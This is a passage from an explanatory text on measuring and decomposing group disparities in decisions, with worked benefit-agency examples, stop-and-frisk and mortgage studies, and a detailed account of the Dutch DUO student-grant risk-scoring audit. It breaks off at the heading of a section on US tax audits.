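For the plain linear surrogate of the benefit agency, the first three terms are 5.36, 3.56 and 8.73 in squared percentage points. They add up to 17.6, which equals the size-weighted criterion V for this split. The third term, about half of the total, is the cross term from squaring a sum, so it belongs to neither birthplace nor income alone. The split in percentage points, 7.7 and 6.3, is easier to explain to a reader who only wants to know about average rates.

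Tierny and colleagues also derive the most accurate linear model that satisfies the constraint. The model standardises the scores within each group and then gives all groups the same average and spread. They tested it on data about crime in American communities, law students' grades and the blood pressure of intensive-care patients. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between the groups' cumulative score distributions.

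| Data | Ordinary linear model | Protected attribute left out | Corrected model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Law school | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Intensive care | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Leaving out the protected attribute removed most of the gap in the law school data but very little of it in the other two datasets, where the remaining variables accounted for the gap. The correction raised the typical prediction error in the crime data from 0.15 to 0.19. It also applies different formulas to different groups, so two people with identical records can receive different scores.

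### Why "unexplained" is not "discrimination" and "explained" is not "justified"

In his 1973 paper, Oaxaca interpreted the part due to different coefficients as the effect of discrimination against women, and many readers still interpret the unexplained part that way. But that part contains the effects of everything the auditor's variables do not capture. *A detailed explanation and graphical representation of the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition method* describes the difference between the intercepts as including the effect of unknown variables. If the agency also looks at the size of the claim, and claimants born elsewhere make larger claims, some of the 8 points may reflect claim size. If they instead make smaller claims, and the agency gives small claims less attention, the true difference in treatment is larger than 8 points.

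Errors in the records have similar consequences. If the agency's files overstate how often people born elsewhere have irregular incomes, the decomposition will count the resulting checks as explained. The SHAP tutorial makes the same point using simulated loans, where the attribution to reported income is identical whether women really earn less or the data understate their earnings.

The explained part can include unlawful treatment even when the records are accurate. The Dutch student-finance agency used a scoring rule with three variables to classify students as high-risk, and two students with the same values always got the same score. A decomposition of these classifications that used the three variables in full detail would therefore leave nothing unexplained. The disadvantage that such a neutral rule causes falls in the explained part, but it can still be indirect discrimination under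 European law.

An organisation can also enlarge the explained part by adding variables. If investigators write "needs further review" on the files of people with foreign names and then check those files, including the note in the surrogate will move most of the disparity into the explained part. The auditor should therefore show the split with several sets of variables, starting with none. For the benefit agency, with everyone else as the reference group, all 14 points are unexplained when no variables are included, and 8 remain unexplained after income is added. The agency then has to show that irregular income is a sound reason for a check, and the auditor has to decide whether income should be held fixed.

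## Direct and indirect effects: which variables to hold fixed

The auditor can't tell from the selection data alone whether to hold income fixed in the benefit example. The choice depends on how the selection process works and what it is for.

Path diagrams help to make the assumptions explicit. An arrow means that one variable influences another, and a dash means that two variables are associated for whatever reason. A simple diagram of the benefit agency has two paths from birthplace to selection:

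- birthplace → selection
- birthplace → income → selection

The influence of birthplace along the upper path is its direct effect, and its influence along the lower path is an indirect effect. Income is a mediator, a variable that passes on part of another variable's influence.

### Omitted and included variables

Leaving out a legitimate factor can overstate the direct effect. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who consider applicants' payment history when the auditor's data do not include it:

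race — payment history → loan decision

If one racial group has worse payment histories on average, a regression that leaves out payment history will suffer from omitted-variable bias, because its estimate of the effect of race will include refusals that result from payment history.

Including too many variables can be just as misleading. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance.

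race — diploma → promotion

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turn the case into a small model. The company promotes only employees with a diploma, whose chance of promotion rises with experience and averages 50%. If 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and experience is unrelated to race, the promotion rates are 35% and 15%. Holding experience fixed leaves the disparity at 20 points. Holding the diploma fixed as well reduces it to zero, although the diploma rule causes all of it, an error called included-variable bias. An auditor who controlled for neighbourhood would miss redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, for the same reason.

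Variables that earlier discrimination has shaped are a harder case, because they may also be relevant to the decision. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, discusses a prosecutor who reads arrest files:

race — neighbourhood policing → prior record → charge

People in heavily policed neighbourhoods tend to have longer records, partly because more police are there to arrest them. Holding prior record fixed is reasonable in an audit of the prosecutor alone, but it understates the disparity in an audit of everything from the first police stop to the charge, because uneven policing is part of what that auditor wants to measure.

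Restricting the data to people the process has selected can even reverse a disparity. Suppose the benefit agency suspends some claimants' payments during a check, and the auditor has records only of the 940 checks. The agency received strong tip-offs about 5% of claimants in each group and checked all of them. Among the remaining claimants, it checked 18% of those born elsewhere but only 3% of the others.

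birthplace → selection ← tip-off

| Claimants checked | Born elsewhere: suspended / checked | Everyone else: suspended / checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong tip-off | 40 / 50 (80%) | 270 / 450 (60%) |
| No strong tip-off | 34 / 170 (20%) | 27 / 270 (10%) |
| All | 74 / 220 (34%) | 297 / 720 (41%) |

Investigators suspend payments more often for claimants born elsewhere, both in cases with a strong tip-off and in cases without one. An auditor who has no data on tip-offs will see only the last row and wrongly conclude that investigators are more lenient towards claimants born elsewhere. Tip-offs are equally common in both groups of claimants, but among the people the agency checked, they are less common for those born elsewhere, because the agency checked that group on weaker grounds.

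### Holding only risk fixed

Jung and colleagues propose holding fixed only the risk that the decision is supposed to address. In their method, risk-adjusted regression, the auditor first uses every recorded variable, including the protected attribute, to estimate each person's risk:

μ = P(a check would find something | record, group)

The auditor then compares decisions at equal risk. With p for the probability of selection, B for group membership and g for a curve fitted to the data, the model is

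ln[p / (1 − p)] = θB + g(μ)

and exp(θ) is the odds ratio between members and non-members with the same estimated risk. A variable such as a diploma counts only to the extent that it predicts what the decision-maker may legitimately care about.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for White ones. Controlling for everything officers had recorded before the frisk reduced this odds ratio to about 1.2. Controlling only for the risk of carrying a weapon raised it from about 1.7 to 2.0 for Black pedestrians and 1.9 for Hispanic ones.

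The figure of 1.2 was too low because the controls included observations such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but are poor predictors of a weapon. The raw figure was also too low, through the same mechanism as in the tip-off example. Among the pedestrians police stopped, an estimated 2.7% of White pedestrians were armed, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians, which suggests that officers had stopped White pedestrians on stronger evidence.

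For the benefit agency, the method turns the argument about income into the factual question of whether irregular income raises the risk of fraud. If it doesn't, and birthplace doesn't either, everyone has the same risk and all 14 points remain. If irregular income does raise the risk, even slightly, holding risk fixed amounts to holding income fixed. The auditor must therefore still ask whether the increase in risk justifies checking people with irregular incomes four times as often as everyone else (20% against 5%).

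An average over risk levels can also hide a disparity that changes direction. At low risk, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians, but at high risk they frisked Black pedestrians more often. Which group appears worse off depends on how the auditor weights the risk levels.

The method's main weakness is that the auditor has to estimate risk from the people the process selected. If officers frisked people who gave suspicious answers and did not record the answers, the model will overstate the risk of those they let go. Even when Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden factor that triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still frisked more often at equal risk. In a newer version of the test, they set a limit on the average error in estimated risk and calculate the smallest and largest disparities consistent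 with that limit and with the share of searches that found a weapon.

Neither test protects against biased labels. A frisk either finds a weapon or doesn't, but a finding of fraud often depends on an investigator's judgement. Suppose that 10% of a certain kind of claimant commit fraud regardless of birthplace, but that investigators also count honest mistakes as fraud if the claimant was born elsewhere, which raises the recorded rate for those claimants to 20%. The agency checks 15% of them. The risk-adjusted comparison matches them with other claimants whose real risk is 20%. The agency checks 15% of those too, so the comparison shows no disparity. But the agency checks only 5% of the other claimants who, like those born elsewhere, have a real risk of 10%.

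### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) divides a disparity by causal path. Besides the protected attribute and the decision, its standard fairness model has only two kinds of variable: confounders, which are associated with the attribute but not influenced by it, and mediators, which the attribute may influence. The analyst does not have to specify the arrows between every pair of variables.

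In the benefit example, let the confounder z be sex and the mediator w be type of income. Half of the claimants born elsewhere are men, compared with a quarter of the others. The share with irregular incomes depends on both birthplace and sex:

| | Men | Women | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born elsewhere | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 35% | 15% | 20% |

Assume that the agency treats men and women with the same birthplace and type of income alike. The decomposition goes from everyone else's selection rate, 8%, to that of claimants born elsewhere, 22%, in three steps:

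1. Let the agency treat everyone else as if they had been born elsewhere, but leave their sex and incomes unchanged. Their selection rate rises to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14%. The direct part is 6 points.
2. Give them the incomes they would have had if they had been born elsewhere. A quarter are men, so 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50% now have irregular incomes, and the selection rate rises to 20%. The indirect part is another 6 points.
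3. Replace them with the real claimants born elsewhere, half of whom are men. The rate rises to 22%. The remaining 2 points are the spurious part, which comes from a difference between the groups that birthplace did not cause.

In symbols, with 1 for birth elsewhere and 0 for everyone else, and with sums over every combination of z and w:

direct = Σ [P(D = 1 | 1, z, w) − P(D = 1 | 0, z, w)] · P(w | 0, z) · P(z | 0)

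indirect = Σ P(D = 1 | 1, z, w) · [P(w | 1, z) − P(w | 0, z)] · P(z | 0)

spurious = Σ P(D = 1 | 1, z, w) · P(w | 1, z) · [P(z | 1) − P(z | 0)]

The direct part equals the 6 unexplained points that the Kitagawa method gave with claimants born elsewhere as the reference group, and the other two parts divide the 8 explained points. The parts can be interpreted causally only if the assumptions hold, in particular that no unrecorded variable influences both income and selection. If poor health makes incomes irregular and causes late paperwork that triggers checks, the formulas will give the wrong split.

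The auditor also has to classify variables correctly as confounders or mediators. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) analysed gender and income twice in the same American census data. With education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, the direct effect accounted for about 16 points of a 19-point disparity. With relationship status and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, 97% of a 17-point disparity was spurious. But the values of relationship status include "husband" and "wife", so holding it fixed comes close to holding gender fixed. The second result is therefore weak evidence that gender has no effect.

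An estimated direct effect can also include the effects of variables missing from the data. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) found a direct effect of race on COMPAS risk scores but no significant direct effect on actual reoffending. They had data on age, gender, criminal history and the current charge, but not on the other answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, which could account for some of the apparent direct effect.

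### Turning a score into a decision

*Mind the Gap* is mainly about the disparity that arises when an organisation applies a threshold to a score. Suppose a company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones, and that it has no other information about them. A model trained on these decisions gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man a score of 0.51. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it will hire all the men and none of the women, so the disparity grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

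Plečko and Bareinboim measure this change with the *margin complement*. For a person with score S and a threshold t, it is

M = (1 if S ≥ t, otherwise 0) − S

In the hiring example, M is 0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. The disparity in decisions is the difference between the groups' average scores (2 points) plus the difference between their average margin complements (98 points). An auditor can divide each difference into direct, indirect and spurious parts.

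Now suppose the benefit agency replaces its staff with software that uses the staff's past selection rates as scores. Claimants born elsewhere score 30% if their income is irregular and 10% if it is regular, while everyone else scores 20% and 5% respectively. The software selects everyone whose score reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Born elsewhere selected | Everyone else selected | Disparity (points) | Added by the threshold | Direct part |
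| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (staff decisions) | 22% | 8% | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| 8% | 100% | 20% | 80 | 66 | 80 |
| 15% | 60% | 20% | 40 | 26 | 0 |
| 25% | 60% | 0% | 60 | 46 | 20 |

With a threshold of 25%, the software selects 600 people, compared with the staff's 940, but the disparity is more than four times as large. With a threshold of 15%, it treats people with the same type of income alike, so an auditor who tested only for a direct effect would find nothing wrong, even though the disparity has almost tripled. A threshold can also reduce a disparity. It would do so at 5%, because the software would select everyone.

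Real scores usually take many more values, so such large jumps are less likely, but an auditor should still measure the disparity in the scores and the disparity in the decisions separately. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that regulators should also judge the two separately. The fact that a variable is a business necessity does not entitle the organisation to enlarge the disparity by rounding.

### The New York mortgage study

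*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) uses public records of 89,465 applications for home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of White applicants, a disparity of 7.5 percentage points. The mediators were income, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio and credit score. Rajamanickam estimated a total effect of 7.9 points from a sample of 30,000 applications. The indirect effect was 6.1 points, about 77% of the total, and the direct effect was 1.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6).

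However, the records contain no credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from lenders' stated reasons for refused ones, so the inferred scores partly reflect the decisions they are used to explain. If a lender refuses a Black applicant with a good score and cites credit history, the study may assign that applicant a poor score and count the refusal as part of the indirect effect. If lenders charge Black borrowers higher interest than their scores justify, the inferred scores will be too low. Both errors would make the estimated direct effect too small.

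Other gaps in the data could make the direct effect look too large. The inferred credit scores hardly differ between the groups, averaging 2.97 for White applicants and 2.79 for Black applicants on a scale from 1 to 5. If the real scores differ more, some of the 1.9 points may reflect creditworthiness. The same applies to savings and employment history, which are also missing. Rajamanickam calculates that an unrecorded factor could account for the entire direct effect if its associations with race and with refusal both had a risk ratio of 1.68, and the real credit score might well be such a factor.

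The proof also has a gap. Rajamanickam accepts that unrecorded variables, such as inherited wealth, influence both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions, but argues that the method still works. However, the proof works only if the outcomes of people with certain finances show what would happen to others if they had the same finances. This is not true if wealthier families help some applicants to lower their debts and also to get approval in other ways. The proof therefore does not establish that 1.9 points is a lower bound on direct discrimination. The raw disparity is well established, and Black applicants had less favourable finances on every recorded measure, but the data cannot support a figure as precise as 77%.

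### Whether race can be a cause

Estimating a direct effect of race requires assuming that race can be a cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) observes that courts and researchers make this assumption when they define direct discrimination as worse treatment caused by race, but that this definition is hard to state precisely.

One objection is that a causal effect compares what would happen under two different treatments, and nobody can assign a person a different race. Many researchers respond by studying the decision-maker instead. For example, an experimenter can change the name on a résumé and measure how the employer's response changes. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes name, dialect and neighbourhood. In their approach, researchers study one element at a time and hold the others fixed.

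The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject the idea of holding everything else fixed while varying race. In their view, the traits society associates with a race are part of what makes it a racial category. Leavitt illustrates this with their example of arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. A prosecutor expects a Black arrestee there but not a White one, so he or she does not see the same situation in two files that differ only in race. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that race "cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment in the counterfactual causal model". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that researchers cannot study the effects of race without making moral judgements.

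Leavitt replies that both sides wrongly assume that a causal effect must hold everything else fixed. Let y(r, v) be a decision-maker's response to a file with race r and other traits v. An effect of race is then any contrast of the form

y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

The traits v and v′ may be identical, which gives the *all-else-equal effect*, or each may be typical of its group, which gives the *within-race effect*. The same approach works for other categories, such as birthplace. In the benefit example, the all-else-equal effect is 6 points if both files have the incomes of everyone else. The effect is 14 points if each file has the incomes typical of its own group, provided that the agency assigns files to investigators at random.

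The choice of which variables to hold fixed can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive. Researchers can therefore calculate an effect without separating race from its associated traits, but they must still decide which traits to include, because the framework takes that list as given. An auditor should state which files the comparison uses and avoid calling any one figure "the effect of birthplace".

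### Asking what an intervention would change

The auditor can avoid the dispute by asking how the disparity would change if something other than race changed. Jackson and VanderWeele asked this in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017), using the wages of Black and White American men who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. By their early forties, the Black men earned about a third less per hour than the White men, a difference of −0.41 in log hourly wages. Jackson and VanderWeele estimated how much of this gap would remain if Black children had the same distribution of test scores, family socioeconomic status or both as White children.

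| What the intervention equalises | Remaining gap in log wages | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Childhood socioeconomic status | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores | −0.14 | 66% |
| Both | −0.11 | 74% |

They also considered equalising test scores only among children of the same socioeconomic status, as standard mediation analysis does. That would leave in place the differences in test scores that arise because more Black children grow up poor.

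These estimates require test scores, but not race, to be a cause of wages. They also assume that no unrecorded variable influences both test scores and wages among men of the same race, age and childhood status. The 66% figure is imprecise because the remaining gap of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10. The results depended heavily on whether the intervention targeted test scores or years of education.

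In the benefit data, giving claimants born elsewhere the same mix of incomes as everyone else would reduce the disparity from 14 points to 6. The agency cannot control claimants' incomes, but it can change its criteria. If it checked people with irregular incomes at the rates it now applies to people with regular ones, it would select 10% of claimants born elsewhere and 5% of everyone else. The disparity would fall to 5 points, all of it from unequal treatment of people with the same type of income.

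## Finding the stage of the process where the disparity arises

To reduce a disparity, an agency has to know which part of its process to change. A model may rank people, staff may choose among them, investigators may report what they find, and an appeals department may review the result. An auditor can trace a disparity through these steps by counting how many members of each group enter and leave each stage.

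### Counting each group through the stages

Suppose the benefit agency selects claimants in two stages. A model flags some claimants, and caseworkers then choose which of those to check.

| Group | Claimants | Flagged | Selected | Share flagged | Share of flagged selected | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born elsewhere | 1,000 | 400 | 220 | 40% | 55% | 22% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 1,800 | 720 | 20% | 40% | 8% |
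| Ratio | | | | 2.0 | 1.375 | 2.75 |

The share of people entering a stage who go on to the next is a conditional rate. If f(g) is the share of group g that the model flags and c(g) the share of those flagged whom the caseworkers select, the overall selection rate is

s(g) = f(g) · c(g)

The ratio between the groups' overall rates is therefore the product of the ratios at each stage, or 2.0 × 1.375 = 2.75. Claimants born elsewhere fare worse at both stages, and the disparity is larger at the model stage. The estimate for the caseworkers is less precise because fewer claimants reach them. The 95% interval for the difference in conditional rates is 17 to 23 percentage points for the model and 10 to 20 for the caseworkers.

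Percentage points are harder to divide between the stages because the split depends on which stage's rate changes first. The calculation starts with everyone else's rates and changes one stage at a time to the rate for claimants born elsewhere. If the share flagged changes first, from 20% to 40%, the selection rate rises from 8% to 16%. Raising the caseworkers' rate from 40% to 55% then takes it to 22%, so the model accounts for 8 points and the caseworkers for 6. If the caseworkers' rate changes first, the selection rate rises from 8% to 11% and then to 22%, so the model accounts for 11 points and the caseworkers for 3.

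The split depends on the order of calculation because an extra flag matters more when caseworkers select more of the people flagged. Multiplying the model's extra 20 points by the caseworkers' extra 15 points gives 3 points that exist only because both stages are unequal, and the calculation assigns these to whichever stage it changes last. The model comes first in time, but that does not determine which stage the calculation should change first.

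The auditor should report the counts, the conditional rates and the ratio at each stage, none of which depends on the order. If the agency wants to know what a repair would achieve, the auditor can calculate the effect of repairing each stage alone. Flagging claimants born elsewhere at 20% would reduce the disparity from 14 points to 3, and selecting 40% of those flagged would reduce it to 8. These reductions of 11 and 6 points add up to more than 14, so the agency should not expect to get both in full if it repairs both stages.

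A conditional rate also depends on who reaches the stage, as in the tip-off example. An auditor who has the model's scores should therefore compare the caseworkers' decisions among people with similar scores.

The multiplication also works only if everyone selected has passed through every stage. If caseworkers can pick people the model did not flag, the auditor has to add up the selections from each risk category. The Kitagawa method then separates the effect of differences in how the groups are spread across the categories from the effect of unequal selection within them. The Dutch student-grant case requires this approach.

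### The Dutch points rule and the staff who used it

In June 2023 journalists reported on lawyers who represented students accused of misusing the Dutch grant for living away from home. Of the lawyers' 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. The education minister later told the lower house of parliament that DUO, the student-finance agency, had to stop using its risk model immediately. Clients of a few lawyers are not a random sample of students, but the figure was a good reason for an audit. DUO commissioned one from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

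Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reconstructed the process. The rule calculated

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest two levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the next two, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points for age and distance ranged from 5 to 120 and were highest for young students registered close to their parents. A correction of up to 30 points depended on the student's age when they left home and when they moved to their current address. Without a correction, a 19-year-old living seven kilometres from their parents scored 78 if they were in the lowest two vocational levels and 52 if they were at university. Scores of 60 or more counted as high risk, so the vocational student was in the high-risk group and the university student was not.

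DUO's staff then worked through regional lists, in principle from the highest score down. They left out some students, such as couples, single parents and those in student houses. They had instructions to look for others, including students registered near their parents, with a family with small children, or at a crowded address. Staff could move a lower-scoring student ahead of a higher-scoring one. The lists also showed students' names. An outside firm visited the selected students at home, DUO decided whether they had broken the rules, and students could appeal.

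Distance from the parents therefore counted twice, once in the score and again in the instructions. In 2014, students in the same postcode area as their parents had an average score 3.7 times the overall average, but their chance of a visit was 8.3 times the average. This suggests that the instructions added to the disparity but doesn't prove it. When staff work down a list and have time for only a few visits, the chance of a visit will rise faster than the score even without extra instructions, much as a threshold enlarges small differences in scores.

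### Where the Dutch disparity arose

Algorithm Audit's first report contained no data on origin. The foundation had considered using the make-up of students' neighbourhoods instead, but rejected the idea because students are not typical of their neighbours. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied counts by origin for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these counts to follow the students who received the grant in 2014 through the process.

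The main comparison was between students of Dutch origin and students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent had been born outside Europe. Students with a European migration background formed a third group, 6.3% of the total.

| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High-risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
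| Home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Violation found | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Appeal | 1,290 | 85.2% |

The last row covers everyone who appealed in 2014, including students who applied for the grant later in the year, so it contains more people than the row above.

Education and distance from their parents' home were the main reasons why the rule rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest vocational levels but 13.2% of those at university. They made up 42.1% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode area, and 11.1% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. They tended to be older, and the rule gave older students fewer points, but this didn't cancel out the effects of education and distance.

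The ratio of 6.2 for home visits, which Algorithm Audit presents as the result for manual selection, compares all grant recipients and so includes the effect of the score. Comparing recipients within each risk category better isolates the staff's contribution to the disparity. The selection rates below are calculated from the published counts, and the last column gives Algorithm Audit's own ratios.

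| Risk category, 2014 | Non-European background: selected | Everyone else: selected | Ratio to students of Dutch origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (60 points or more) | 11.5% of 15,400 | 2.3% of 27,400 | 5.5 |
| Low (1 to 59 points) | 0.6% of 26,300 | 0.3% of 145,500 | 1.8 |
| Unknown (no distance available) | 0.6% of 13,000 | 0.3% of 21,000 | 2.3 |
| All | 3.7% of 54,800 | 0.6% of 193,900 | 6.2 |

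The selections by category add up to 3,180 students, not 2,810. The larger number probably includes students whose visit could not take place. The share with a non-European background is about 63% in both cases.

The overall disparity between students with a non-European background and everyone else is 3.1 percentage points. With everyone else as the reference group, the Kitagawa method attributes 0.3 points to the risk categories and 2.8 to unequal selection within them. With students with a non-European background as the reference group, it attributes 1.5 points to the categories and 1.6 to unequal selection within them. In both calculations, at least half of the disparity arose after the rule had put students into these categories.

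Some of that could still be due to the score, because staff started at the top of the list. Students with a non-European background made up 43.5% of the highest category, which began at 80 points. If staff had made all their high-risk selections from that category without regard to origin, about 43.5% of those selected would have had a non-European background, but the actual share was 73.9%. A finer ranking within the category could account for part of this difference of about 30 percentage points.

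Algorithm Audit found no indication that prejudice among individual officials caused the disparity, but investigating the cause was outside the scope of its study. The instructions are a plausible cause. Leaving out student houses, for instance, would shift checks towards students with a non-European background if they were less likely to live in one. The names on the lists are another possible cause, and group totals can't separate the two. An auditor would need the individual files, including living arrangements, to compare students who differed only in origin.

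In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, but 3.6 times as likely to be selected for a visit. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed the disparity that year. By then the grant went mainly to vocational students, and many of those born outside Europe had no recorded distance to their parents, which put them in the unknown category.

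The two-group split also combines migrants with their children, whose results differed. In 2014, children of non-European migrants were 12.5% of grant recipients but 32.5% of the highest risk category and 70.3% of those who appealed. Students born outside Europe were 9.5% of recipients and 14.8% of those who appealed. Most of the excess was therefore among students born in the Netherlands, whom a split by birthplace would have counted with everyone else.

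### How uneven checking produces uneven findings

An agency that checks one group more often will find more violations in it, even if both groups break the rules equally often. In the benefit example, if 30% of checks in each group uncover fraud, claimants born elsewhere account for 66 of the 282 detected cases, or 23%, although they make up 10% of the population.

The error can carry over into the next round of decisions. If the agency trains a new model on these records and treats everyone it didn't check as honest, the model will estimate a fraud rate of 6.6% for claimants born elsewhere (66 of 1,000) and 2.4% for the others (216 of 9,000). The ratio of these rates is 2.75, the same as the ratio of the old selection rates. Allocating checks in proportion to the predicted risk will then reproduce the old disparity and generate new data that appear to confirm it. To avoid this feedback,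 the agency has to count violations per check instead of per person and make some of the checks at random.

The same problem may have affected the design of DUO's rule, even though the rule did not learn from new data. DUO set the weights in 2010 using 934 students, and no documentation explains how it chose those students. If staff picked them by hand, any group that staff checked too often could have received too much weight.

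Uneven checking explains only part of the disparity in violations found by home visits in 2014. Students with a non-European background received 63% of the visits, so they would have accounted for 63% of the violations if every visit had been equally likely to find one. They actually accounted for 86%. The counts imply that about 60% of visits to these students found a violation, compared with about one in six visits to other students. Their rate of detected violations was therefore about 22 times as high, because they received 6.1 times as many visits per student and had 3.6 times as many violations found per visit.

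Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of violations among students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. The factor of 6.1 supports this, but the factor of 3.6 needs another explanation, and DUO could cite it in its defence. However, the factor of 3.6 does not establish that these students broke the rules more often. About 88% of those selected had a high-risk score, compared with 54% of the other students selected, so the visits to the two groups covered different kinds of cases. Investigators may also have judged similar situations differently, but Algorithm Audit could not test this.

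DUO could have answered the question with random checks, but it had made too few. It checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 and found violations in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases, or about 25 students in total, which is not enough to compare groups. If the 2014 rate held for all recipients, about 9,000 students were breaking the rules. DUO found 1,240 of them, and the origin of the rest is unknown.

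Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit in which DUO found no violation. This figure measures the burden of such visits, and it doesn't depend on which group broke the rules more often among the students DUO never visited.

Algorithm Audit found no disparity at the appeals stage. DUO upheld appeals equally often whatever the student's origin, and students with a non-European background made up about the same share of appeals as of violations. They made up between 79% and 85% of those who appealed in each of the four years studied. Appeals did not undo the disparity from the earlier stages, because DUO only reviewed cases that those stages had produced.

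### Clustering without origin data

Most organisations can't get origin counts from a statistics office. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem in DUO's rule without such counts. Their program starts with all students in one cluster. At each step it splits the cluster in which high-risk classification varies most into two groups of students with similar education, age and distance. It keeps a split only if both groups are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than before.

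To guard against false alarms from the search, Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on 80% of the records and tested them on the remaining 20%, correcting for the number of clusters tested. The differences persisted in this test. They used the official counts only after this, to estimate the share of students with a non-European background in each cluster.

| Main characteristic | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
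| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| More often in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

An auditor could have used the clusters to decide where to look, for example by asking who the high-risk students were in a mostly vocational cluster where half counted as high risk. But large differences between clusters were almost certain, because the program grouped students by the same three variables that the rule used to score them. Even a rule unrelated to origin would produce clusters with high and low shares of high-risk students. All the evidence about origin came from the official counts.

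The three clusters also account for less than half of the disparity. If students of different origins had the same high-risk rate within each cluster, 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of everyone else would have been high risk, a gap of 10 points. The actual figures, leaving out students with an unknown distance, were 37% and 16%, a gap of 21 points. The cluster boundaries also depend on the clustering settings. An earlier run in Algorithm Audit's addendum put 27,196 students in the highest-risk cluster, all in the upper two vocational levels, and 53% of them had a high-risk score.

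Holstege and colleagues applied the program only to the risk score. The program could also group students by their chance of a home visit. But if its only inputs were education, age and distance, it would put two students with the same values in the same cluster, even if staff had treated them differently because of their names. Clustering can show which recorded characteristics are associated with a high selection rate, but an auditor still needs information on origin to measure the disparity between groups.

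### What followed for the agency and the students

The government apologised on 1 March 2024, two months before the origin counts were available. It relied on a study by the consultancy PwC, which had used the neighbourhood data that Algorithm Audit rejected. The education ministry's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* quotes PwC's conclusion that DUO had probably checked applicants from neighbourhoods with many residents of migration background more often than the risk profile implied. The origin counts later confirmed the direction of that finding and showed how large the disparity was at each stage.

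DUO had missed an earlier chance to find the disparity. After a scandal over childcare benefits, the agency examined whether its risk model discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone had considered indirect discrimination then. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the Dutch data protection authority also concluded that the algorithm had discriminated indirectly and that DUO had never evaluated how it worked.

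In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. According to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, more than 10,000 students were eligible, and the 61 million euros already mentioned were for these refunds. The decision covered students of every origin, because its legal basis was that DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. *Studiefinanciering*, a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van OCW in April 2026, says that DUO made the first repayments in September 2025 and acknowledges that students may have suffered further financial and personal damage.

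The ministry and DUO are working on a new way of checking the grant. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, citing DUO as an example, as Advalvas reported in *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). Ending risk scoring would remove the first source of the disparity. But in 2014 staff also selected students with a non-European background more often within every risk category, so a new process would need counts by origin at the manual stage too.

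## A full audit: race and tax audits in the United States

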